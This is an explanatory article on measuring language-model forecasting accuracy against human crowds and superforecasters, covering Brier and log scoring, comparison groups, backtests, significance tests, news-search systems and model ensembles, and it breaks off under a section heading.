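# The measured accuracy of language-model forecasters against human crowds and superforecasters, 2023–2025

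## How forecasts are scored and who the human comparison groups are

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the evidence rather than by extending a data series with a statistical model. For years, public platforms and tournaments have run competitions in which people give probabilities for questions about elections, wars, product launches and prices, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Since 2023, researchers have asked large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, the same kind of question and compared their forecasts with people's.

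Published studies disagree on how accurate language models are compared with human forecasters. Some find models as accurate as a human crowd, others find them well behind skilled forecasters, and several measurements from 2026 put the best systems about level with the best people. The models changed a great deal over those years, but the studies also differ in their questions, scoring methods and human comparison groups. Readers who don't know these differences can easily misread the main results.

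### Questions and the Brier score

A forecasting question needs enough detail that nobody can argue about the answer afterwards. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five platforms, each with a background text, resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the answer) and a set of dates. Their sample question was "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" According to the background, SpaceX had received a launch licence on 14 April and called off an attempt on the 17th because of a frozen valve. Under the criteria, the answer was Yes if the rocket left the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April, was due to close on the 30th, and resolved Yes on the 20th, when Starship flew. The rocket exploded a few minutes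 later, but this didn't affect the answer because the criteria covered only its departure from the pad.

Most studies score the answers with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave (f) and the outcome (o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), averaged over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If it does not happen, the 50% forecast still scores 0.25, but the 60% forecast scores 0.36 and the 80% forecast scores 0.64. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, so researchers treat 0.25 as the score of a forecaster who knows nothing.

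Squaring the error also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper", and some scores that look reasonable lack it. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives an example. Suppose forecasters earned points equal to the probability they gave to the correct answer, and the question was whether a fair die would show a six. The honest forecast of 17% would earn 0.72 points on average, while a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80.

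Percentage accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a related fault in that it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. Several papers on language models report it next to the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against ever using it as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

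A forecaster can get a good Brier score through two different abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely outcomes from unlikely ones at all. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful.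 She also gets a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

Among real models too, the best calibrated is not always the most accurate. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) computed a calibration index for twelve models, a weighted average of the squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The open model Falcon-180B had the best index, 0.027, but a middling Brier score of 0.21. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best Brier score, 0.15, despite a much worse calibration index of 0.075. The exact values mean little because the study used only 31 questions.

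Metaculus measured both abilities in its first tournament for bots, automated forecasting systems built on language models, in the third quarter of 2024. Events that the leading bots together gave about a 29% chance happened 12% of the time, which is a calibration error. The bots' average forecast was 21 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on questions that resolved No, compared with a difference of 36 points for the professional human forecasters. Metaculus pointed out that a simple formula can correct much of the calibration error. Poor discrimination is harder to repair, because adjusting the numbers cannot separate two events that a bot rated as equally likely.

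### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus instead bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. This log score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. When the event does not happen, the same change worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02, because that score can never exceed 1.

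The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average, and the peer scores on any one question add up to zero. Metaculus uses a "spot" version in its bot tournaments, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes. A peer score depends on who else entered, so a score of 15 among Metaculus's general users isn't comparable to a score of 15 among bots.

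The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with a field of two. Metaculus gives the formula for a question that resolves Yes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ humans' probability)

If a question resolves No, the score uses the probabilities of No instead. A score of zero means the bots and humans did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. For example, if the humans gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave about 65.5%, the ratio of the bots' probability to the humans' is 0.819 and the score is −20.

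An average score of −20 over a whole tournament means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did, on a geometric average. This is because the mean of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, and e to the power −0.2 is 0.819. The 18% is relative to the humans' probability, not a difference in percentage points, and on questions with a numeric answer it refers to probability density. Metaculus recorded almost this result, −20.03, in the second quarter of 2025. The spring 2026 result of −1.25 means about 1.2% less.

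An average head-to-head score doesn't show how often each side won or by how much. In spring 2026, the humans did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average was close to zero because, as Metaculus explains, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A head-to-head score also can't be converted into a difference in Brier scores without the individual forecasts.

### The human comparison groups

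"Human-level" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that regularly puts fresh questions to models, compared them with ordinary members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a public tournament on Metaculus and used the other entrants. The main groups are these:

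| Group | Who forecasts | What counts as the group's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey median | Paid or recruited volunteers without special skill; Karger and colleagues had 500, with about 49 answers per question | The middle answer |
| Tournament median | Anyone who signs up; 843 people entered the tournament that Schoenegger and Park used, and a typical question had 37 forecasts when GPT-4 answered | The middle forecast at a given time |
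| Market price | Traders on sites such as Polymarket and Manifold | The current price, read as a probability |
| Individual superforecaster | One person with an outstanding record | That person's own probability |
| Superforecaster median | Karger and colleagues had 39, with about 8 answers per question | The middle answer |
| Team of Pro forecasters | Ten people whom Metaculus hired on the strength of their record on its platform | The middle forecast of the team |

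The groups differ in how much time they had and whether they could confer, as well as in skill. Karger and colleagues gave their public volunteers one hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, and also asked for written reasons. Their superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The Pro forecasters have three days per question and can also read and comment on each other's work. Skill explains some of the gap between the superforecaster median of 0.096 on ForecastBench and the public median of 0.121, but the extra time and discussion presumably explain some of it too.

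Skill matters, though. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, from September 2026, cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. In that study, superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters predicting 60 days ahead.

Many entrants in public tournaments answer a few questions and leave, so a bot's percentile can depend on whether they are counted. Metaculus reported that one of its own bots finished 37th of 551 in the site's Summer 2025 Cup, roughly the top 6%. By Metaculus's count, the bot was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is well below the middle.

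A crowd forecast is any single probability that combines many people's forecasts. It is usually harder to beat than the individual forecasters because their errors point in different directions and partly cancel. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores, which measure squared error, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. These average about 0.117, while the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference, about 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. The improvement equals the variance for any group on any question, so the mean forecast never scores worse than its members' average score, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

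The crowd's average forecast can do worse than its best member, as it did here. But the person who said 90% would have to be right on question after question to stay ahead, and few people are. Platforms mostly use medians, which follow no such exact rule but behave in much the same way. Metaculus reports that its crowd forecast has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

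Combining forecasts does not cancel errors that all the forecasters share, and weak forecasters can make a group less accurate. In the spring 2026 tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Groups of two to ten leading bots scored around −2, but groups of 30 or more did clearly worse.

### Why scores from different question sets do not compare

In three studies that drew on questions from the second half of 2023 and January 2024, human crowds had Brier scores of 0.07, 0.149 and 0.19. The 0.07 is the median forecast's score in Schoenegger and Park's study, on 23 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. The 0.19 is the median forecast's score in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, on 31 questions from the next Metaculus tournament. The later score is nearly three times worse because the questions were harder or the crowd was less lucky,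 not because Metaculus users had become that much worse at forecasting. With so few questions, luck could explain much of the difference.

GPT-4 alone scored 0.20 in the first of those studies, and the median of twelve models scored the same in the second. The first study reported a clear defeat for GPT-4 and the second reported no significant difference from the crowd because the human score had changed.

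The crowd's Brier score of 0.149 comes from Halawi and colleagues, who used 914 test questions from five platforms. In that set, the crowd scored 0.104 on questions from Metaculus and 0.200 on questions from Manifold. Some of this difference may reflect better forecasters on Metaculus, but much of it can come from the questions alone. A forecaster who knows only an event's base rate, b, and always states it has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so everyone tends to score better on a benchmark full of unlikely events.

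The mix of questions also affects which forecaster scores better. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no insight into the coin-flips averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, who can't tell which rare events will happen but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is better.

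Scoring rules also differ in how they treat unresolved questions. When a ForecastBench question from a prediction market had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored the forecast by its distance from the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome. This removes the p(1 − p) part of the error, which even a forecaster who knew the true probability p could not avoid, so the scores are lower than Halawi and colleagues' method would give for the same forecasts.

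A fair comparison scores forecasters on the same questions at the same time, or at least reports what an uninformed forecaster would have scored. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does both on a sample of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, using the base rate as the uninformed forecast. ForecastBench now adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

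### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, models forecast before anyone knows the answers. Examples include Schoenegger and Park's tournament, ForecastBench and the Metaculus bot tournaments. Paleka and colleagues call this approach the gold standard, because a model cannot have read about an outcome that has not happened yet. A model could still look up human forecasts, so Metaculus hides the Pro forecasts from the bots.

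Live tests are slow. The spring 2026 tournament stopped taking questions in mid-April, and the full analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on 2 September. Live tests also tend to be small, at least when human experts have to answer every question. The Pro team and the bots had 99 scored questions in common that season.

A backtest uses questions that have already resolved and tries to limit the model to information available at an earlier date. Halawi and colleagues used questions published from June 2023 onwards, after their models' training data ended, and searched only for news articles published before each simulated forecast date. They got 914 test questions this way without having to wait for outcomes. Backtesting also lets developers change a system and rerun it on the same questions, which doesn't work with human forecasters because they remember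 the outcomes. The weakness is leakage, in which information from after the simulated forecast date reaches the model. This can happen in several ways, and even a little leakage can inflate a score.

### No significant difference is not equality

Many claims that models have caught up with human forecasters rest on a statistical test that found no significant difference in accuracy. The test's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasters were equally accurate. A high p-value means the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but when there are few questions, the data will also be consistent with a wide range of differences.

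Schoenegger and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.20 for the median of their twelve models and 0.19 for the human median (p = 0.850). Based on the spread of scores they report, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04. Halawi and colleagues found that their system scored 0.03 worse than the crowd, a gap that would have been too small to detect with the 31 questions in the Schoenegger study.

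Evidence for equality requires a different test, in which researchers choose a margin small enough to ignore and show that the true gap probably lies inside it. Schoenegger and colleagues ran such a test, though they had not planned it in advance, and found the two crowds equivalent within a margin of 0.081. They acknowledge that these bounds are quite wide. On ForecastBench, the gap between superforecasters and the general public was 0.025, less than a third of that margin. Even allowing for the different questions, it is hard to regard 0.081 as negligible.

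A confidence interval, the range of true values that the data leave plausible, is often more helpful than the p-value. The Pro team's lead over the bots was not significant at the usual level in either the last quarter of 2024 or spring 2026. In 2024, the 95% interval for the bots' score ran from −18.8 to 1, which is consistent with anything from a heavy defeat to a tie. In 2026 it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so at worst the bots gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did. Metaculus rightly warned that the 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie", but its interval excludes the much larger deficits that were still plausible in 2024.

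The same care applies to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute tested the leading system against the superforecaster median and got p = 0.41, which it correctly describes as a failure to reject equal accuracy. The comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024.

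### Who holds what

Halawi and colleagues are the main source for the view that a model with news search comes close to a human crowd, and Schoenegger and colleagues for the view that averaging many models matches one. Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that the best humans were still clearly ahead, and Metaculus found the same in the second quarter of 2025. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the human comparison group is sometimes a crowd of volunteers and sometimes a panel of superforecasters.

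The Forecasting Research Institute cautiously supports the view that the gap closed in 2026, calling parity "likely". The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that models could not compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he calls them close. The Metaculus results fit that description, with the Pro team 0.26 points ahead (p = 0.935) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

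Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the institute's reading. Its *Not So Fast* objects that a sports database can resolve some of the questions ForecastBench counts as tests of judgment about real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

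## The claim that models with news search come close to the crowd

The claim grew out of an early failure in 2023, when Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 the 23 yes-or-no questions from a three-month Metaculus tournament. The questions covered subjects such as a strike by American car workers, an Indian moon landing and the Black Sea grain deal. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, consider reasons on both sides and take account of base rates (how often similar events had happened before). It also included the background text and resolution criteria from Metaculus. Schoenegger and Park entered the first probability GPT-4 produced and did not update it. Because the human crowd could revise its forecasts as news came in, they compared GPT-4's forecast with the crowd's median at the end of the same day.

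On 23 questions, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample (p = 0.003). The crowd's forecast was closer to the outcome than GPT-4's on 18 questions. The crowd was on the right side of 50% on 22 questions, compared with 16 for GPT-4.

Schoenegger and Park also found that GPT-4's score did not differ significantly from 0.25, the score for always saying 50% (p = 0.23). This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than GPT-4's loss to the crowd. The spread of scores they report implies a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.28 for GPT-4's true average, so GPT-4 may have had some skill that 23 questions were too few to detect.

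GPT-4 couldn't search the web, and its training data ended before the tournament began. The background text from Metaculus made up for only part of this. On some questions the prompt also included the crowd's current median, but GPT-4's accuracy on those questions was not significantly different from its accuracy on the rest (p = 0.085). Schoenegger and Park suggested that later studies give models internet access and combine several forecasts.

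Halawi and colleagues did both. They first tested 14 models without news on their 914 test questions, and most scored about 0.25 or worse. The best, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, against 0.149 for the crowd. The best models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and Mistral scored between 0.215 and 0.238. Asking a model to reason in writing before giving its probability made no consistent difference. Google's Gemini Pro improved from 0.243 to 0.230, GPT-4 barely changed, and Meta's Llama-2-13B worsened from 0.226 to 0.268, which is worse than always answering 50%.

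### How the system works

The system that Halawi and colleagues built finds news articles, produces six forecasts from them and averages the six.

To find articles, a language model first writes search queries. It writes some directly from the question and others from sub-questions that it breaks the question into. For an election, the direct queries are about polls, while the sub-questions lead to searches on campaign finances, the economy and foreign affairs. The two sets of queries overlapped very little, so the system uses both. It sends them to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News.

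This brings in many irrelevant articles, so GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, rates each one's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, keeping the details relevant to the question. The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries, ordered by relevance instead of date. Halawi and colleagues chose this number and order because they gave the best Brier score on a separate set of validation questions, all resolved before June 2023.

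The forecasting prompt has the model restate the question and add any background it has from training. The model then gives reasons why the answer might be No and why it might be Yes, weighs them by importance, and states a first probability. Last, it checks whether that probability is overconfident or underconfident, considers base rates, and gives a final probability.

Three of the six forecasts come from GPT-4, using this prompt and the two next-best prompts. The other three come from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, on selected examples. To produce the examples, they ran the system on older questions with known answers. For each question and simulated date, they gathered two sets of articles and gave each set to two models, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, under four prompts. This produced 16 attempts per question and date, and 73,632 in all,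 each with written reasoning and a forecast.

They kept an attempt only if its forecast was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's and had a better Brier score, which left 13,253 attempts. Without the 15-point limit, the selection would have favoured overconfident forecasts. If the crowd gives 70% to an event that happens, a forecast of 99% scores much better, and a model trained on many such forecasts would become overconfident. As a further precaution, they set the probability in each training example to the average of the model's forecast and the crowd's. Their budget covered training on only the 6,000 most recent examples.

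Human forecasts therefore helped shape the system, but only those on older questions. In the main test, the system did not receive the crowd's probabilities for the questions it was answering.

The last step combines the six forecasts into a trimmed mean, an average that gives less weight to the most extreme values. The trimmed mean did better on the validation questions than the four alternatives, which included the median and the plain mean.

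### The result on 914 questions

Halawi and colleagues tested the system at up to five simulated dates per question, most of them soon after the question opened. They averaged the Brier scores for each question across its dates, then averaged the results across questions. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, each with a standard error of 0.003. A standard error measures how far a result would typically move if the researchers drew a new sample of questions. The system's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 71.5% of cases, and the crowd's in 77.0%.

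How close the system's score of 0.179 is to the crowd's 0.149 depends on the baseline. The best model without news trailed the crowd by 0.059, and the full system trailed it by 0.030, so the system closed about half of the gap. Relative to always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, the system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement. This was a large advance on what Schoenegger and Park had found a few months earlier, but the system was still clearly behind the crowd, by several times the standard error of the gap. The gap also varied considerably by topic and platform, and leakage may have helped the system because the test was a backtest.

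To find out which parts of the system mattered, Halawi and colleagues removed some of them and ran the test again. Researchers call this an ablation. Put in order from the simplest version to the most complete, the scores are:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model, simple prompt, no news | 0.208 |
| GPT-4 with the system's reasoning prompts, no news | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with the reasoning prompts and news | 0.186 |
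| Full system, with the fine-tuned model added | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News accounts for 0.020 of the total improvement of 0.029, fine-tuning for 0.007 and the reasoning prompts for 0.002. The split between news and fine-tuning depends partly on the order in which they were removed. Halawi and colleagues never ran the fine-tuned model without news, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning would have helped a model without articles.

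After fine-tuning on all 13,253 examples, the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.183 by itself when given the news, slightly better than GPT-4 with news and no fine-tuning. Because the crowd forecast made up half of each target probability, it isn't clear whether the training improved the models' reasoning or mainly taught them to give numbers more like a human crowd's.

### Whether the system beats the crowd when it can choose its questions

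The abstract of the paper also says that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". Halawi and colleagues argue that human forecasters don't answer every question on a platform at every possible date, so a machine should be free to choose as well. They looked at the validation questions to see where the system did best compared with the crowd, and arrived at three conditions:

- The crowd's own forecast is between 30% and 70%.
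- The date is one of the first three of the five simulated dates.
- The search has found at least five relevant articles.

On the test questions that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 (standard error 0.005) and the crowd 0.247 (standard error 0.004). This subset contains 22% of the forecasts and 43% of the questions.

The evidence for this win is weak. Halawi and colleagues call it significant, at more than 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.006, and the lead of 0.007 would be little more than one standard error. The true standard error could be smaller, because both sides forecast the same questions and probably did badly on the same ones. It could also be larger, because the calculation treats repeated forecasts on one question as separate evidence.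 Halawi and colleagues warn that their standard errors are probably too small for this reason.

Both scores are also very close to 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, so neither the system nor the crowd did much better than that on these questions. The first condition makes a poor crowd score almost inevitable. Because of the p(1 − p) term in the expected score, even a perfectly calibrated crowd can't expect to do better than 0.21 when all its forecasts fall in that range. The system's forecasts weren't restricted to that range.

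The first condition also requires the crowd's forecast, because the system would be used only when the crowd was unsure. That could still be useful on a forecasting platform, where the crowd's forecast is available anyway, but not for a question that no crowd has answered.

On the test questions, only two of the three conditions improved the system's results relative to the crowd's. When the crowd was unsure, the system beat it by 0.002, down from 0.047 on the validation questions (0.199 against 0.246). Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a rule because it worked well on one set of questions and then try it on another. Restricting the test to early dates narrowed the crowd's overall lead from 0.030 to 0.024, but requiring five or more articles widened it slightly, from 0.030 to 0.033. Both the system and the crowd scored better on questions with more news coverage.

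Newer models show the same general pattern. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet real money on events. Without seeing the market price, each model made forecasts at five points in each market's life, both with and without web search. The paper's skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model was more accurate than the market.

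With search, all ten models were less accurate than the market overall, but seven were more accurate when its price was between 40% and 60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best in that range, with a skill score of +0.301. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, every model was much less accurate than the market. Claude was also more accurate than the market just after it opened (+0.167) and much less accurate just before it closed (−0.829).

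On the same measure, Halawi and colleagues' system would score about +0.03 on its selected questions and −0.20 overall. Claude scored −0.068 overall, meaning its Brier score was about 7% worse than the market's. The comparison is rough because the questions and human forecasters were different, but it suggests that models with search had moved closer to the crowd by early 2026.

Claude's lead on uncertain markets is much larger than the one in the 2024 study, but there are reasons for caution. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, the group contains only 129 forecasts per model, and the searches relied on date filters to keep out later news. Identifying uncertain markets also requires the market price, just as the 2024 system needed the crowd's forecast.

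### How much search helps

The next large test, the first round of ForecastBench, did not support the 2024 ablation's suggestion that news was the most valuable part of the system. Karger and colleagues used the same retrieval system and gave its article summaries to newer models. On the full set of 1,000 questions, all three models did worse with news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score went from 0.123 without news to 0.143 with it, GPT-4o's from 0.128 to 0.137, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.134 to 0.139. On the 200 questions that people also answered, Claude again did slightly worse with news (0.122 to 0.127), while GPT-4o did slightly better (0.137 to 0.133).

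News may have had little to add for two reasons. Half of the overall score came from dataset questions, such as whether a chess player's rating will rise, and few journalists write about those. On the market questions, the prompts in these comparisons already included the crowd's forecast, which reflects whatever the crowd has read. But neither reason explains why Claude scored worse with news on the full set, both on dataset questions (0.184 with news, 0.169 without) and on market questions (0.101 with news, 0.078 without). The articles apparently made its forecasts somewhat worse.

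Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, argue that the earlier searches were simply not good enough. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses agentic search, in which the model decides what to look for, reads the results and then searches again in light of them. In the older method, which they call non-agentic, the model writes a few queries at the start and has to work with whatever comes back. They compared both methods on ForecastBench questions, using two commercial search services that they do not name:

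| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, non-agentic | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, non-agentic | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

The weakest search barely improved the score, which fits what Karger and colleagues found. The best search improved it modestly, by 0.009. Switching from the worse search service to the better one helped by about 0.004, slightly more than switching from non-agentic to agentic search did.

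The gain from search was much larger on the 76 questions that came from prediction markets. Without market prices, the system scored 0.116 with no search and 0.085 with agentic search. Giving it the market price but no search improved its score to 0.103, about 42% of the improvement from agentic search. Alur and colleagues conclude that prices can substitute for search, which partly explains why news showed no benefit in studies that put prices in the prompt.

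Their own figures give this explanation only limited support. If the price had made the news redundant, search should have helped much less when the price was in the prompt. But it still improved the score by 0.028, from 0.103 to 0.075, compared with 0.031 without the price. Poor search seems the more likely reason for the earlier results, although 76 questions are too few to settle it.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, which ruled out leakage. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, their system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is far worse than always saying 50%. Presumably the model without search gave confident forecasts about situations that had changed since its training data ended. The market price scored 0.1111, too close to the score with search for so few markets to show a difference. For another 1,750 forecasts on markets that were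 still open, the researchers measured the squared distance from the market price instead of the outcome. Search reduced this figure from 0.091 to 0.052.

Search improved the same system's score by 0.009 on one set of questions and by 0.26 on another. All 64 markets closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, and recent news matters most for questions that are about to resolve. Without that news, a model may not be able to tell that an event has nearly happened or has become impossible.

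Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. Search raised the models' skill scores by 0.73 to 1.71 just before the markets closed, but changed them by only −0.08 to +0.21 just after the markets opened. The skill score exaggerates this difference because the market's Brier score tends to be small near the close, so the same absolute improvement raises the skill score more. Even so, all ten models gained more from search near the close than near the opening.

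Search also made some forecasts worse, lowering the skill score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date that Lee and colleagues tested. On political markets, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell far behind it with search (−0.484).

More searching doesn't reliably help either. In that study, Claude did best on questions where it ran four to seven searches, and worse where it ran thirteen or more. It may have searched longer on harder questions, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) avoids this problem by running two search strategies on the same 37 Polymarket events. In one, GPT-5.4 set out a quantitative model of the question and then searched for the numbers it needed. In the other, it searched freely and then built the model. The first strategy used 11.7 searches on average, against 23.9 for the second,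 and had a slightly better Brier score (0.080 against 0.088). With 37 events, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the extra searches brought no visible benefit.

Metaculus has compared search services using bots that share a prompt and a forecasting model and differ only in where they get their news. In Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, covering early 2025, Wilson and Bash found that a bot using the news search service AskNews did better than bots using Exa and Perplexity, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, reports that the best service changed from season to season across the three it covered, and that none had a statistically significant advantage.

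The spring 2026 tournament included eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, including one with no search. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Perplexity bot had the highest average peer score, 3.47, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. The AskNews bot came second with 3.23. It scored higher than the bot without search, but their intervals overlapped. Only three bots had intervals that did not overlap with the AskNews bot's, and all three used search.

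This is surprising because removing search made forecasts much worse in the live test by Alur and colleagues. The spring tournament covered a wider range of questions, and DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then, perhaps less able to use the search results. Noise is a simpler explanation. The intervals are wide enough to hide a real benefit from search, and certainly wide enough to hide a difference between services as small as the one in the *AIA Forecaster* ablation.

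The tournaments provide a little evidence in favour of agentic search. In the autumn 2025 season, a Metaculus bot with agentic search came 10th of 134, while the best of Metaculus's simpler bots came 14th. Metaculus also surveyed 39 of that season's bot makers and found a correlation of 0.42 between the number of research sources a bot used and its score. Prize winners used 1.75 sources on average, compared with one for the others. But people who pay for extra sources probably also put more work into the rest of their bots. In the spring 2026 survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, the correlation among 42 bots was only 0.19 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.23).

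## The claim that averaging many models matches a human crowd

Halawi and colleagues got most of their improvement by giving models news. Schoenegger and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked twelve models the same questions and took the median answer. They borrowed the idea from human crowds, whose members' errors partly cancel. Models' errors will cancel this way only if the models make different mistakes.

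### Why averaging needs independent errors

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60%, and two models' forecasts are each off by 20 percentage points. If the forecasts are 80% and 40%, their average is exactly right, but if both are 80%, the average is still 20 points too high.

Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the correlation between the errors determines how much averaging helps. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together. If n models have errors of the same typical size s, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the typical error of their average is:

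typical error = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

For models that typically miss by 20 points, the formula gives these errors, in percentage points:

| Number of models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 16.3 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 17.9 |

Averaging twelve independent models cuts the error by more than two thirds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging twelve cuts it by about a quarter, and adding another 88 barely reduces it further. Adding more of these correlated models never brings the error below 14.1 points, the level two independent models would reach.

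The formula also assumes that the models don't all err in the same direction. If every model overestimates by 10 points, so does the average. A median has the same weakness, although it protects against one or two wildly wrong models.

Language models probably make similar mistakes, because they learn from much the same internet text and several products can run on one underlying model. Karger and colleagues found that accuracy on individual questions was "quite correlated across models" on ForecastBench. Some of that correlation arises because surprising events lower every forecaster's accuracy, so the correlation overstates how similar the models' mistakes are.

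### Twelve models and a tournament crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a live test on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024, whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000, and whether at least four of nine large European cities would have a white Christmas.

The twelve models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models such as Mistral-7B. Three had internet access. The group was less varied than twelve unrelated models would be, because it included GPT-4 both with and without Bing search, Google's PaLM 2 both directly and through the Bard chatbot, and both Llama-2-70B and a variation of it, Solar.

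The researchers asked every model each question three times within 48 hours of the question opening, and included the background text and resolution criteria from Metaculus. They collected 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts. Some were missing because of technical faults, and others because models declined to answer. The ensemble's forecast for each question was the median of all the forecasts collected for it.

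The ensemble scored 0.20, significantly better than always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026) and not significantly different from the human median's 0.19 (p = 0.850).

### How much the tie proves

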